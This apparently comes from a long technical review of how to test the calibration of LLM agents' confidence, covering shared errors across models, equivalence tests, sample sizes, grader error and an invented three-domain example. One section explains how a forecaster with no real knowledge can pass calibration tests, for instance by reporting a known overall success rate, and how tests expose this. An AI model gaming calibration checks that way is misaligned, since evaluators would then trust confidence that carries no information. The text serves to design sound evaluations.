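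A more accurate model can be less reliable when its repeated answers to a question are unanimous. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) resampled small models eight times on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables. Qwen3-8B was right on 69.9% of the questions and unanimous on 82%, and its unanimous answers were wrong 23% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 60.1% and unanimous on 36%, but its unanimous answers were wrong about 14% of the time.

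Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, and drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks. If $n$ of the samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two wrong samples match is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Turning reasoning on raised this number in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on the competition problems of MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. The number also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers, so the increase wasn't just a result of the reasoning mode failing on different questions.

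Reasoning also cut the share of questions that most samples got wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement still ranked answers well. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning and from 0.87 to 0.96 without it. These are far above the 0.61 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, partly because Althoubi's benchmarks include mathematics problems with no options to guess from.

Althoubi also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to samples with higher confidence. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Weighting changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases.

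### Does a second model help?

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples. On SciQ, a set of science questions, these errors did not become rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while other errors became much rarer. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for separating other errors from right answers, but only 0.46 for the repeated errors. The low figure follows almost directly from the definition, since errors repeated in every sample have the lowest possible entropy, which can't be higher than that of right answers.

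Scores that don't depend on agreement are more informative. Across the same two kinds of error, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.63 for P(True) and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a probe trained on the model's activations. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from comparing models' answers. Among the answers a model gave consistently, wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than correct ones did.

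A second model can help detect errors without writing its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave the first model's answer to a second model and measured how low a probability the second model assigned to the words. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this measure had a mean AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The method did worse in one test on TriviaQA, where using Qwen2.5-7B to score Llama-3-8B's answers gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own token probabilities.

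The more often a second model repeats the first one's mistakes, the less it can add. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14 (71%). Shuffling the answers would have produced 38% agreement. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 9.6% is a share of questions that includes some Llama got right, while the 71% covers only questions both models missed. Wrong answers are also more likely to match by chance when there are four options than when answers are free-form.

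GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made errors on the same items in the financial study. Both models answered 4,264 items, and they would have shared about 45 errors if their errors were independent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova counted 282 shared errors, and both models were highly consistent in 159 of them. The excess is large, but its precision is hard to judge because the items are variations on at most 800 questions. Some of the excess must also come from questions that are hard for both models.

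### When two models accept a false claim

In the simplest form of checking, two models each judge whether a claim is true, and the system accepts the claim if both say yes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when both accept a false claim. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ equal 1 when the first and second model accept a given false claim, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates at which this happens. As with the two steps of a task, the chance of both is $p_1p_2$ plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, so

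$$P(E_1 = 1, E_2 = 1) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both would accept 0.5% if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.4 between their errors raises this to 3.1%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

Gorbett and colleagues measured both terms for 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They compared the models' yes-or-no outputs with probes trained on their activations, after adjusting the outputs to have the same rate of yes answers as the probes. False agreement fell from 13.3% of false claims with the outputs to 9.1% with the probes. Nearly all of this drop came from lower error rates, which cut the product $p_1p_2$ from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation term hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

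### A claim and its opposite

Computing false agreement this way requires labels that mark which claims are false, but some shared errors can be found without labels. Suppose one claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and another is that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and an evaluator can know this without checking the arithmetic.

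| What both models do | Result | What an evaluator without labels sees |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "smaller", reject "larger" | Both right | A consistent pair of verdicts |
| Accept "larger", reject "smaller" | Shared error | A consistent pair of verdicts |
| Accept both claims | Shared error | A contradiction |

The share of pairs on which both models accept both claims is therefore a lower bound on false agreement. If both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, false agreement is 10%, and the evaluator can show without labels that it is at least 6%.

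The check cannot detect a mistake that the models consistently share, because it looks the same as a shared right answer. Swapping "true" and "false" in the answer key for a pair would leave the models' verdicts unchanged but turn agreement on the truth into a shared error. Further analysis of the verdicts cannot raise the lower bound without an assumption about which claims are true. The usual assumption is that errors are independent, but this can be badly wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used a standard estimator that relies on this assumption to set an upper limit on the rate of false agreement. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, the actual rate exceeded that limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

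The check works best on models that contradict themselves. With the models' ordinary outputs, it certified 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, but largely because the models were biased toward answering yes. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for that bias, the range was 30% to 78%. One type of probe, trained on both claims of each pair, seldom contradicted itself on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For these probes, the check certified only 5% of false agreement on BoolQ, and in 73% of cases both probes classified the false claim as true and the true claim as false. A low rate of shared contradictions is therefore no evidence that two models share few errors.

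For a coding agent, the two claims could be "this patch fixes the bug" and "this patch does not fix the bug". The guarantee holds only if exactly one claim is true, so an evaluator would have to define what counts as a fix before asking.

### Different families and unfamiliar data

People often use models from different developers to guard against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the average correlation from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures are for probes that use the difference between the average activations on true and false claims. With logistic regression probes, false agreement was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

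The formula shows why the benefit is small. Among the three families with more than one model, pairing across families cut the correlation term from 4.9% to 3.8%, but the product of the error rates rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%. The net difference of about one point disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much more useful than checking who built its models.

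To find false claims that both models accept, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the two models' activations. This step does need labels. With the average-difference probes, the detector had an AUROC of 0.82 on new claims from its training dataset, but only about 0.65 on a dataset it had not seen. It did worse than chance in 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and unseen dataset, so reviewers relying on it in those cases would have checked the wrong claims.

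Reading both models also did not improve the detector. A version that read only the better model performed slightly better, and ordinary probes trained to separate true claims from false ones reached 0.90 within a dataset. A better reading of a single model would therefore also catch the shared errors that the detector could find.

A simpler score measures how far each probe's output is from 0.5 and flags the agreed claims for which the smaller of the two distances is lowest. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Its AUROC was 0.77 with logistic regression probes and 0.71 with the other kind. Both are higher than either detector's AUROC on unseen data, but the comparison favors the simpler score because its probes had been trained on the dataset used for this evaluation. Of the tenth of agreed claims it ranked most doubtful, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed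 claims.

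## What results would refute a claim of calibration

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident by 0.34 about finished patches. When it assessed the same attempts three quarters of the way through, it was underconfident by 0.10. "Claude Opus 4.5 is calibrated" is therefore too vague to test. A testable claim names five things:

- The event. "The hidden tests pass" and "a maintainer would accept the patch" can have very different success rates.
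- The confidence score, including the prompt or context that produces it, since a change of context alone can reverse a comparison between two scores.
- The population of tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found overconfidence on difficult tests but substantial underconfidence on easy ones, so the choice of tasks can decide the result.
- The time of asking. Lin and colleagues found that pooling estimates from different points in a trajectory hid overconfidence that appeared only late.
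- The tolerance, meaning the largest error that would still count as calibrated.

No real agent is perfectly calibrated, so a claim of calibration without a tolerance is false before anyone tests it. The tolerance should depend on the loss an error causes. Suppose a user gains 1 unit from a success, loses 4 from a failure, and acts when the agent's confidence reaches 0.8. If the true chance of success at that confidence is $0.8 - \delta$, she loses $5\delta$ units per task on average, so a tolerance of 0.05 means accepting an average loss of up to 0.25 units per task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its tolerance in a similar way, treating differences of up to 5 percentage points within its top group of models as negligible because the next group is 30 to 48 points behind. An evaluator has to fix the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterward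 she can always find one that the agent meets.

### Seven claims

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Calibrated on average | The overconfidence gap is outside the tolerance |
| Calibrated in every domain | The gap is outside the tolerance in at least one domain |
| Informative about which tasks fail | AUROC between different tasks is below a minimum set in advance, such as 0.60 |
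| Informative about which attempts fail | AUROC between attempts at the same task is below such a minimum |
| Transferable to a new domain | A correction fitted without the new domain leaves a gap there that is outside the tolerance |
| Better calibrated than another score | The other score has a smaller calibration error on the same trials |
| Reliable when models agree | Agreed answers are right less often than claimed, by more than the tolerance |

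In every row, the whole confidence interval has to be on the refuting side, not just the estimate.

After execution, GPT-5.2-Codex's mean confidence on the 100 tasks was 73% and its success rate was 35%. If the tasks were independent, the 90% interval for the gap between them runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.46. That refutes the first claim for any tolerance below 0.30. The same experiment refutes a claim about agreement, since only 13% of the predictions on which all three models agreed before execution were right. It does not settle the third claim, because the AUROC of 0.58 has a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70.

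The code-using agent that Xuan and colleagues trained is probably a counterexample to the second claim, because it was well calibrated on one set of mathematics problems but badly overconfident on a harder set.

Refuting one claim may not refute the others. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking an agent for its confidence. All three gave numbers well above the success rate, but they were still useful for ranking.

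### Why failing to reject calibration doesn't confirm it

Calibration tests usually take perfect calibration as the null hypothesis, as Jürgens and colleagues do in their review of such tests. An agent therefore passes unless the data show that it is miscalibrated, and with little data almost any agent will pass.

Suppose an agent reports 0.8 confidence on every task, but its true success rate is 70%. On 50 independent tasks, an exact test at the 5% level rejects perfect calibration only if the agent succeeds on 33 or fewer. That happens 32% of the time, so the agent passes the other 68% of the time despite a true gap of 0.10.

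Sun and colleagues suggest that if their confidence interval for calibration error includes zero, a developer can argue that the model is "indistinguishable from being calibrated" on the test data. This argument is correct but weak, because such an interval can also include large errors. Their interval for the Alzheimer's model ran from 0 to 8.3%, so it is compatible with perfect calibration and also with an error well above 5%. Someone who wants to rely on the model needs to know the upper end of the interval.

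Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 40,000 independent trials and a success rate near 0.7, the standard error of the gap is 0.0023, so a harmless gap of 0.01 is more than four standard errors from zero. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes both problems in audits of pricing models, where ordinary tests miss real disparities in small datasets and flag trivial ones in large datasets.

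*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) deals with the large-sample problem by widening the null hypothesis, so that the check rejects a forecaster only if the data show an error larger than a tolerance. Valentin presents this as a form of equivalence testing, but the check still assumes the forecaster is calibrated to within the tolerance unless the data show otherwise. Applied to the 50 tasks above with a tolerance of 0.05, the rule would pass the agent with a true gap of 0.10 more than nine times in ten. The rule may be acceptable for deciding whether to withdraw a system that has already earned trust, but it can't establish that a new agent is calibrated.

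### The equivalence test

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the agent. Its null hypothesis is that the agent is miscalibrated by at least the tolerance $\delta$, in one direction or the other:

$$H_1: G \le -\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_2: G \ge \delta,$$

where $G$ is now the true overconfidence gap. The evaluator tests each hypothesis separately at the 5% level, and the agent passes only if she rejects both. Statisticians call this the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. It gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

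Running two tests doesn't double the error rate here. If the true gap is 0.05 or more, the agent can pass only if the evaluator wrongly rejects $H_2$, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Equivalence testing for functional data* (2014) classifies the procedure as an intersection-union test, which reaches its conclusion only if every component test succeeds.

*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of control policies, uses the interval to reach one of three verdicts, and the same rule works for calibration. An interval entirely inside the tolerance supports the claim, one entirely outside refutes it, and anything else leaves it undecided. The verdict can differ from that of a test of perfect calibration:

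| Estimated gap | 90% interval | Perfect calibration | Calibrated within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Rejected | Supported |
| 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | Not rejected | Undecided |
| 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | Rejected | Undecided |
| 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 | Rejected | Refuted |

If trials depend on one another, the standard error used for the interval must account for that dependence. The agent with a gap of 0.06 over 40 repositories had a corrected standard error of 0.038, which gives an interval from about 0 to 0.12, so the test doesn't establish whether the agent is calibrated.

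### How many trials are enough

An equivalence test needs enough trials for a calibrated agent to have a good chance of passing. With an outcome variance of $p(1-p)$ and a true gap of zero, the number of independent trials for 80% power is about

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)\,(z_{0.95} + z_{0.90})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{0.21 \times (1.645 + 1.282)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 720$$

for a success rate of 0.7 and a tolerance of 0.05. The value 1.645 comes from the two 5% tests. The value 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of missing, which is split between estimates that are too high and estimates that are too low. If the trials have a design effect of 2.8, the number rises to about 2,000.

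| Tolerance | True gap | Independent trials | Trials at a design effect of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 180 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 720 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 1,440 | 4,000 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 2,000 | 5,600 |

The third row is more realistic for planning, because an agent good enough to pass will rarely have a gap of exactly zero.

Many published experiments are too small to support a claim of calibration to within 0.05. With 100 independent tasks and a success rate near 0.7, the 90% interval for the gap between confidence and success rate extends about 0.075 on either side of the estimate, so it can't fit between −0.05 and 0.05. An experiment of this size can still refute the claim if the gap is large, as Kaddour and colleagues' did.

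A user who worries only about overconfidence can drop one of the two tests. Valentin recommends one-sided checks for safety-critical systems because excessive caution is usually less dangerous. Showing that the gap is below 0.05, with no limit on underconfidence, takes about 520 independent trials instead of the 720 needed for both tests.

### Opposite errors at high and low confidence

As in the example of 100 tasks, opposite errors can cancel in the average gap. Suppose an agent reports 0.9 on half of its tasks and is overconfident by 0.10 there, but is underconfident by 0.10 on the other half. Its average gap is zero, so given enough trials it would pass an equivalence test of that gap at any tolerance. A user who acts only on the tasks at 0.9 would still be relying on confidence that is 0.10 too high.

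Valentin considers this kind of cancellation the worst failure for safety, because the forecasts look reliable overall but are unreliable where the forecaster is most certain. The remedy is to make a separate claim for each level of confidence. At a tolerance of 0.05, the formula requires about 310 independent trials at a confidence of 0.9 and about 860 at 0.5, where outcomes vary more.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows that an evaluator can test whether ECE is within a set tolerance in general only if the confidence score is piecewise constant, which means that it takes the same value over whole groups of tasks. If nearly every task gets its own value, no finite sample can rule out success rates that swing up and down between neighboring values. An agent that states round numbers meets the condition. For a token-based score, the evaluator can fix a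 few levels in advance and round every score to the nearest one, but the result then applies to the rounded score. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) instead replaces ECE with rankECE, which can be tested without this restriction.

### Several domains

The claim that some domain fails needs a different test from the claim that every domain passes. Suppose an agent's calibration gap is exactly at the tolerance in each of three domains, and the evaluator tests each domain at the 5% level for a gap beyond the tolerance. If the domains are independent, she has a 14% chance of wrongly finding at least one failure. With ten domains, the chance is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of domains, so with three domains she tests each at the 1.67% level and uses intervals of 2.13 standard errors on each side instead of 1.645.

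A claim that the agent passes in every domain needs no correction for multiple testing. If the agent is outside the tolerance in even one domain, it can pass overall only by wrongly passing in that domain, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the number of domains.

Requiring an agent to pass in every domain lowers the test's power. An agent with an 80% chance of passing in each of three independent domains has only a 51% chance of passing in all three. Restoring 80% power overall requires 93% power in each domain, which takes about 1,000 independent trials instead of 720, or about 2,800 correlated trials if the design effect is 2.8.

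The same logic applies to drug trials. The FDA, the US agency that approves medicines, warns that testing more endpoints (the outcomes used to judge a drug) makes a false conclusion about at least one of them more likely, unless the analysis adjusts for the number tested. It also notes that requiring a drug to succeed on all of several endpoints makes a false claim of effectiveness less likely but may make the trial more likely to miss a real benefit.

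### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about individual tasks. Dawid (1982) pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a weather forecaster who always gave the long-run frequency of rain would be well calibrated. She doesn't need to know the frequency beforehand. If she learns each outcome before making the next forecast, she can report $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ rainy days out of $n$, and she will be calibrated in the long run if the frequency of rain converges.

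Dawid's main theorem concerns what a forecaster should expect of herself. Suppose her probabilities are coherent (they obey the laws of probability) and she learns each outcome before the next forecast. Someone picks a subset of the forecasts by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. Let $\pi_k$ be her mean forecast over the first $k$ days, counting only those in the subset, and $p_k$ the frequency of rain on the same days. By her own probabilities, if the subset keeps growing, it is certain that

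$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0.$$

A coherent forecaster is therefore sure that she will turn out to be calibrated, however badly she has done so far. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, since no sensible forecaster has that much faith in herself. The theorem doesn't guarantee that she will actually be calibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that for any coherent forecaster there is some possible sequence of weather on which she is miscalibrated. For example, it could rain on exactly those days when her forecast is below one half.

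The condition about feedback matters for agents. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) considers a coherent forecaster who gets no feedback about a set of events she regards as interchangeable. She expects to be calibrated on them only if she also regards them as independent. The agent that couldn't tell whether a repository's software would install was in this position. It was right to report 0.7 on all ten tasks, even though it could expect a success rate of either 0% or 100%.

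*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who randomizes can make her forecasts match the observed frequencies as closely as she likes in the long run, even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. The adversary may know her method and all her past forecasts, but not the random draw behind her current forecast. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of this research, gives a short proof based on game theory. If the adversary had to announce a strategy first, the forecaster could compute the true probability of each outcome, round it to a fixed grid and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem for two-player games then implies that some randomized strategy does as well against an adversary who announces nothing.

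A forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes can also pass better tests of the same kind. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that such a forecaster can pass a test on any sequence of outcomes if the test rarely rejects a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. Suppose a test covers a single forecast and the true probability is 0.5. Both outcomes are common, so a test that rarely rejects the truth has to accept a forecast of 0.5 whichever one occurs. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by saying 0.5. The theorem extends this to any fixed number of forecasts. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among known tests.

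The theorem has several conditions, and later researchers escaped it by dropping one or another:

- The test sees only the forecasts that the forecaster actually made. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. But *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* shows that such tests need predictions that depend on data nobody has observed yet. An evaluator can hardly get these from a human expert. She can get some of them from an agent, by running copies of it on invented histories.
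- The forecaster has unlimited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra described a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which is believed to be hard.
- Any process might generate the outcomes. If the evaluator can safely rule out most processes in advance, some tests do separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones.
- The forecaster is alone. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) checks whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others predicted. An informed forecaster always passes, and uninformed ones fail except in a small set of cases.

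The last of these tests is easy to apply to agents. Suppose one agent reports 0.6 on every task, another reports 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half, and both are calibrated. When the evaluator splits the first agent's trials by the second agent's forecasts, she finds success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, although the first agent reported 0.6 for both groups. Dawid's theorem suggests a similar check with a single agent. She can select tasks by something known beforehand, such as the number of files involved, and check whether the agent is still calibrated on them.

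The strategies of Foster and Vohra and of Sandroni pose little threat to ordinary benchmarks, because they need the result of each trial before the next forecast, and most benchmarks don't give it. They matter more for an agent that works for months and sees how its tasks turn out. On a benchmark without feedback, the realistic way to pass without knowing which tasks will succeed is to learn the overall success rate in advance, perhaps from a published leaderboard or from training on similar tasks, and forecast it every time. Testing whether confidence is informative would expose this, because a constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5. So would comparing the agent's Brier score with that of the best constant forecast. Foster and Vohra note in their survey that proper scoring rules are good for comparing forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster when nobody knows the true probabilities.

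### When the grader is wrong

All these tests treat the grader's mark as the truth. Suppose instead that the grader gets each attempt wrong with probability $e$, whether it succeeded or failed. A true success rate of $p$ then becomes a measured rate of

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p).$$

With $e = 0.10$, a true rate of 70% becomes $0.63 + 0.03 = 66\%$. A calibrated agent that reports 0.70 therefore appears overconfident by 0.04. In a test with 720 independent trials and a tolerance of 0.05, its chance of passing falls from 80% to about 14%.

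Symmetric grading errors pull every measured success rate toward 50%. If 10% of outcomes are misgraded, a true rate of 95% becomes 86%, and a true rate of 30% becomes 34%. A calibrated agent then looks overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a fault in the agent. Grading errors that are unrelated to confidence also lower AUROC. At the same error rate and a true success rate of 70%, a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.65.

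Grading errors in one direction can make a miscalibrated agent look calibrated. If weak unit tests accept 10% of failed patches, a true success rate of 70% is measured as 73%, and an agent that reports 0.73 on every task looks calibrated. A model used as the grader may have the same effect if it shares the agent's mistakes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also warns that the rule for marking answers correct can substantially change which confidence-scoring method ranks best.

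If the error rate is known and symmetric, the evaluator can recover the true rate from

$$p = \frac{p' - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

The correction also magnifies random error, so at $e = 0.10$ the number of trials needed rises from 720 to about 1,200. Regrading a random sample of attempts gives an estimate of $e$. With 200 regraded attempts and an error rate near 10%, uncertainty about $e$ adds a standard error of about 0.01 to the estimate of the true rate, which is small but not negligible compared with a tolerance of 0.05.

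### A complete test in three domains

The following plan tests one imaginary agent on software repairs, database queries and web research questions. The evaluator publishes it before running anything.

The event is that the grader accepts the final submission. The score is the probability that the agent states right after submitting, under a fixed prompt, without seeing any results. The population is a published list of repositories, databases and research topics. The evaluator draws 280 of each at random and uses ten tasks from each one, for a total of 2,800 tasks per domain. At a design effect of 2.8, these give as much information as 1,000 independent trials, enough for an 80% chance that an agent with no gap anywhere passes in all three domains. One task from each of 1,000 repositories would be as informative and require far fewer runs, if that many repositories were available.

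The tolerance for the gap is 0.05 and the minimum AUROC is 0.60. Every claim is tested on the first attempt at each task, except the claim about attempts at the same task, for which the agent attempts 300 of the tasks eight times each. All intervals use standard errors clustered by repository, database or topic. The evaluator uses Bonferroni-corrected intervals to decide whether any domain fails, and 90% intervals for everything else.

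All the results below are invented.

| Domain | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap | Standard error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.015 | −0.015 to 0.035 |
| Database queries | 0.74 | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.014 | −0.043 to 0.003 |
| Web research | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.075 to 0.125 |

| Claim in the plan | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
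| The gap is within 0.05 on average, with equal weight for each domain | 0.03 (0.016 to 0.044) | Supported |
| The gap is within 0.05 in every domain | 0.10 for web research (0.068 to 0.132 after correction) | Refuted |
| AUROC between tasks in the same domain is at least 0.60 | 0.68 (0.66 to 0.70) | Supported |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task is at least 0.60 | 0.53 (0.50 to 0.56) | Refuted |
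| Recalibration fitted on software and databases brings the web research gap within 0.05 | 0.06 (0.035 to 0.085) | Undecided |
| Stated confidence has a smaller average absolute gap than the raw token score | 0.043 against 0.120, a difference of 0.077 (0.06 to 0.09) | Supported |
| When a second model gives the same answer to a web research question, it is right at least 90% of the time | 82% (80% to 84%) | Refuted |

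The average gap of 0.03 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so a test would have rejected the hypothesis of perfect calibration. The gap is still small enough to support the registered claim, but that result depends on weighting the domains equally. For a user whose work is two thirds web research and one sixth each of the other two domains, the average gap would be 0.065, and the claim would be undecided.

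The agent's confidence distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones, but not good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A developer could use it to decide which tasks to give to a person, but shouldn't use it to choose among eight patches for the same bug.

A language model graded the web research answers, so the plan also has people regrade 300 of them. Suppose they find that the grader misjudged 2% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones. The corrected gap is then 0.09, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.13, and the claim is still refuted. If both error rates were 4%, the lower end of the interval would be just under 0.05 and the verdict would change to undecided.

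Each verdict has its own error rate of about 5%, so a developer who planned to advertise whichever of the seven claims passed would need to correct for choosing among them.

The gap between mean confidence and success rate in the software result is only 0.01 because two larger errors nearly cancel. On the half of the repairs where the agent was more confident, its mean confidence was 0.90 and it succeeded on 82%, an error of 0.08. On the other half, its mean confidence was 0.52 and it succeeded on 58%, an error of −0.06. The plan contained no claim about separate levels of confidence, and the evaluator noticed the pattern only after looking at the data. She should register a new claim about it and test that claim on repositories she hasn't used yet.
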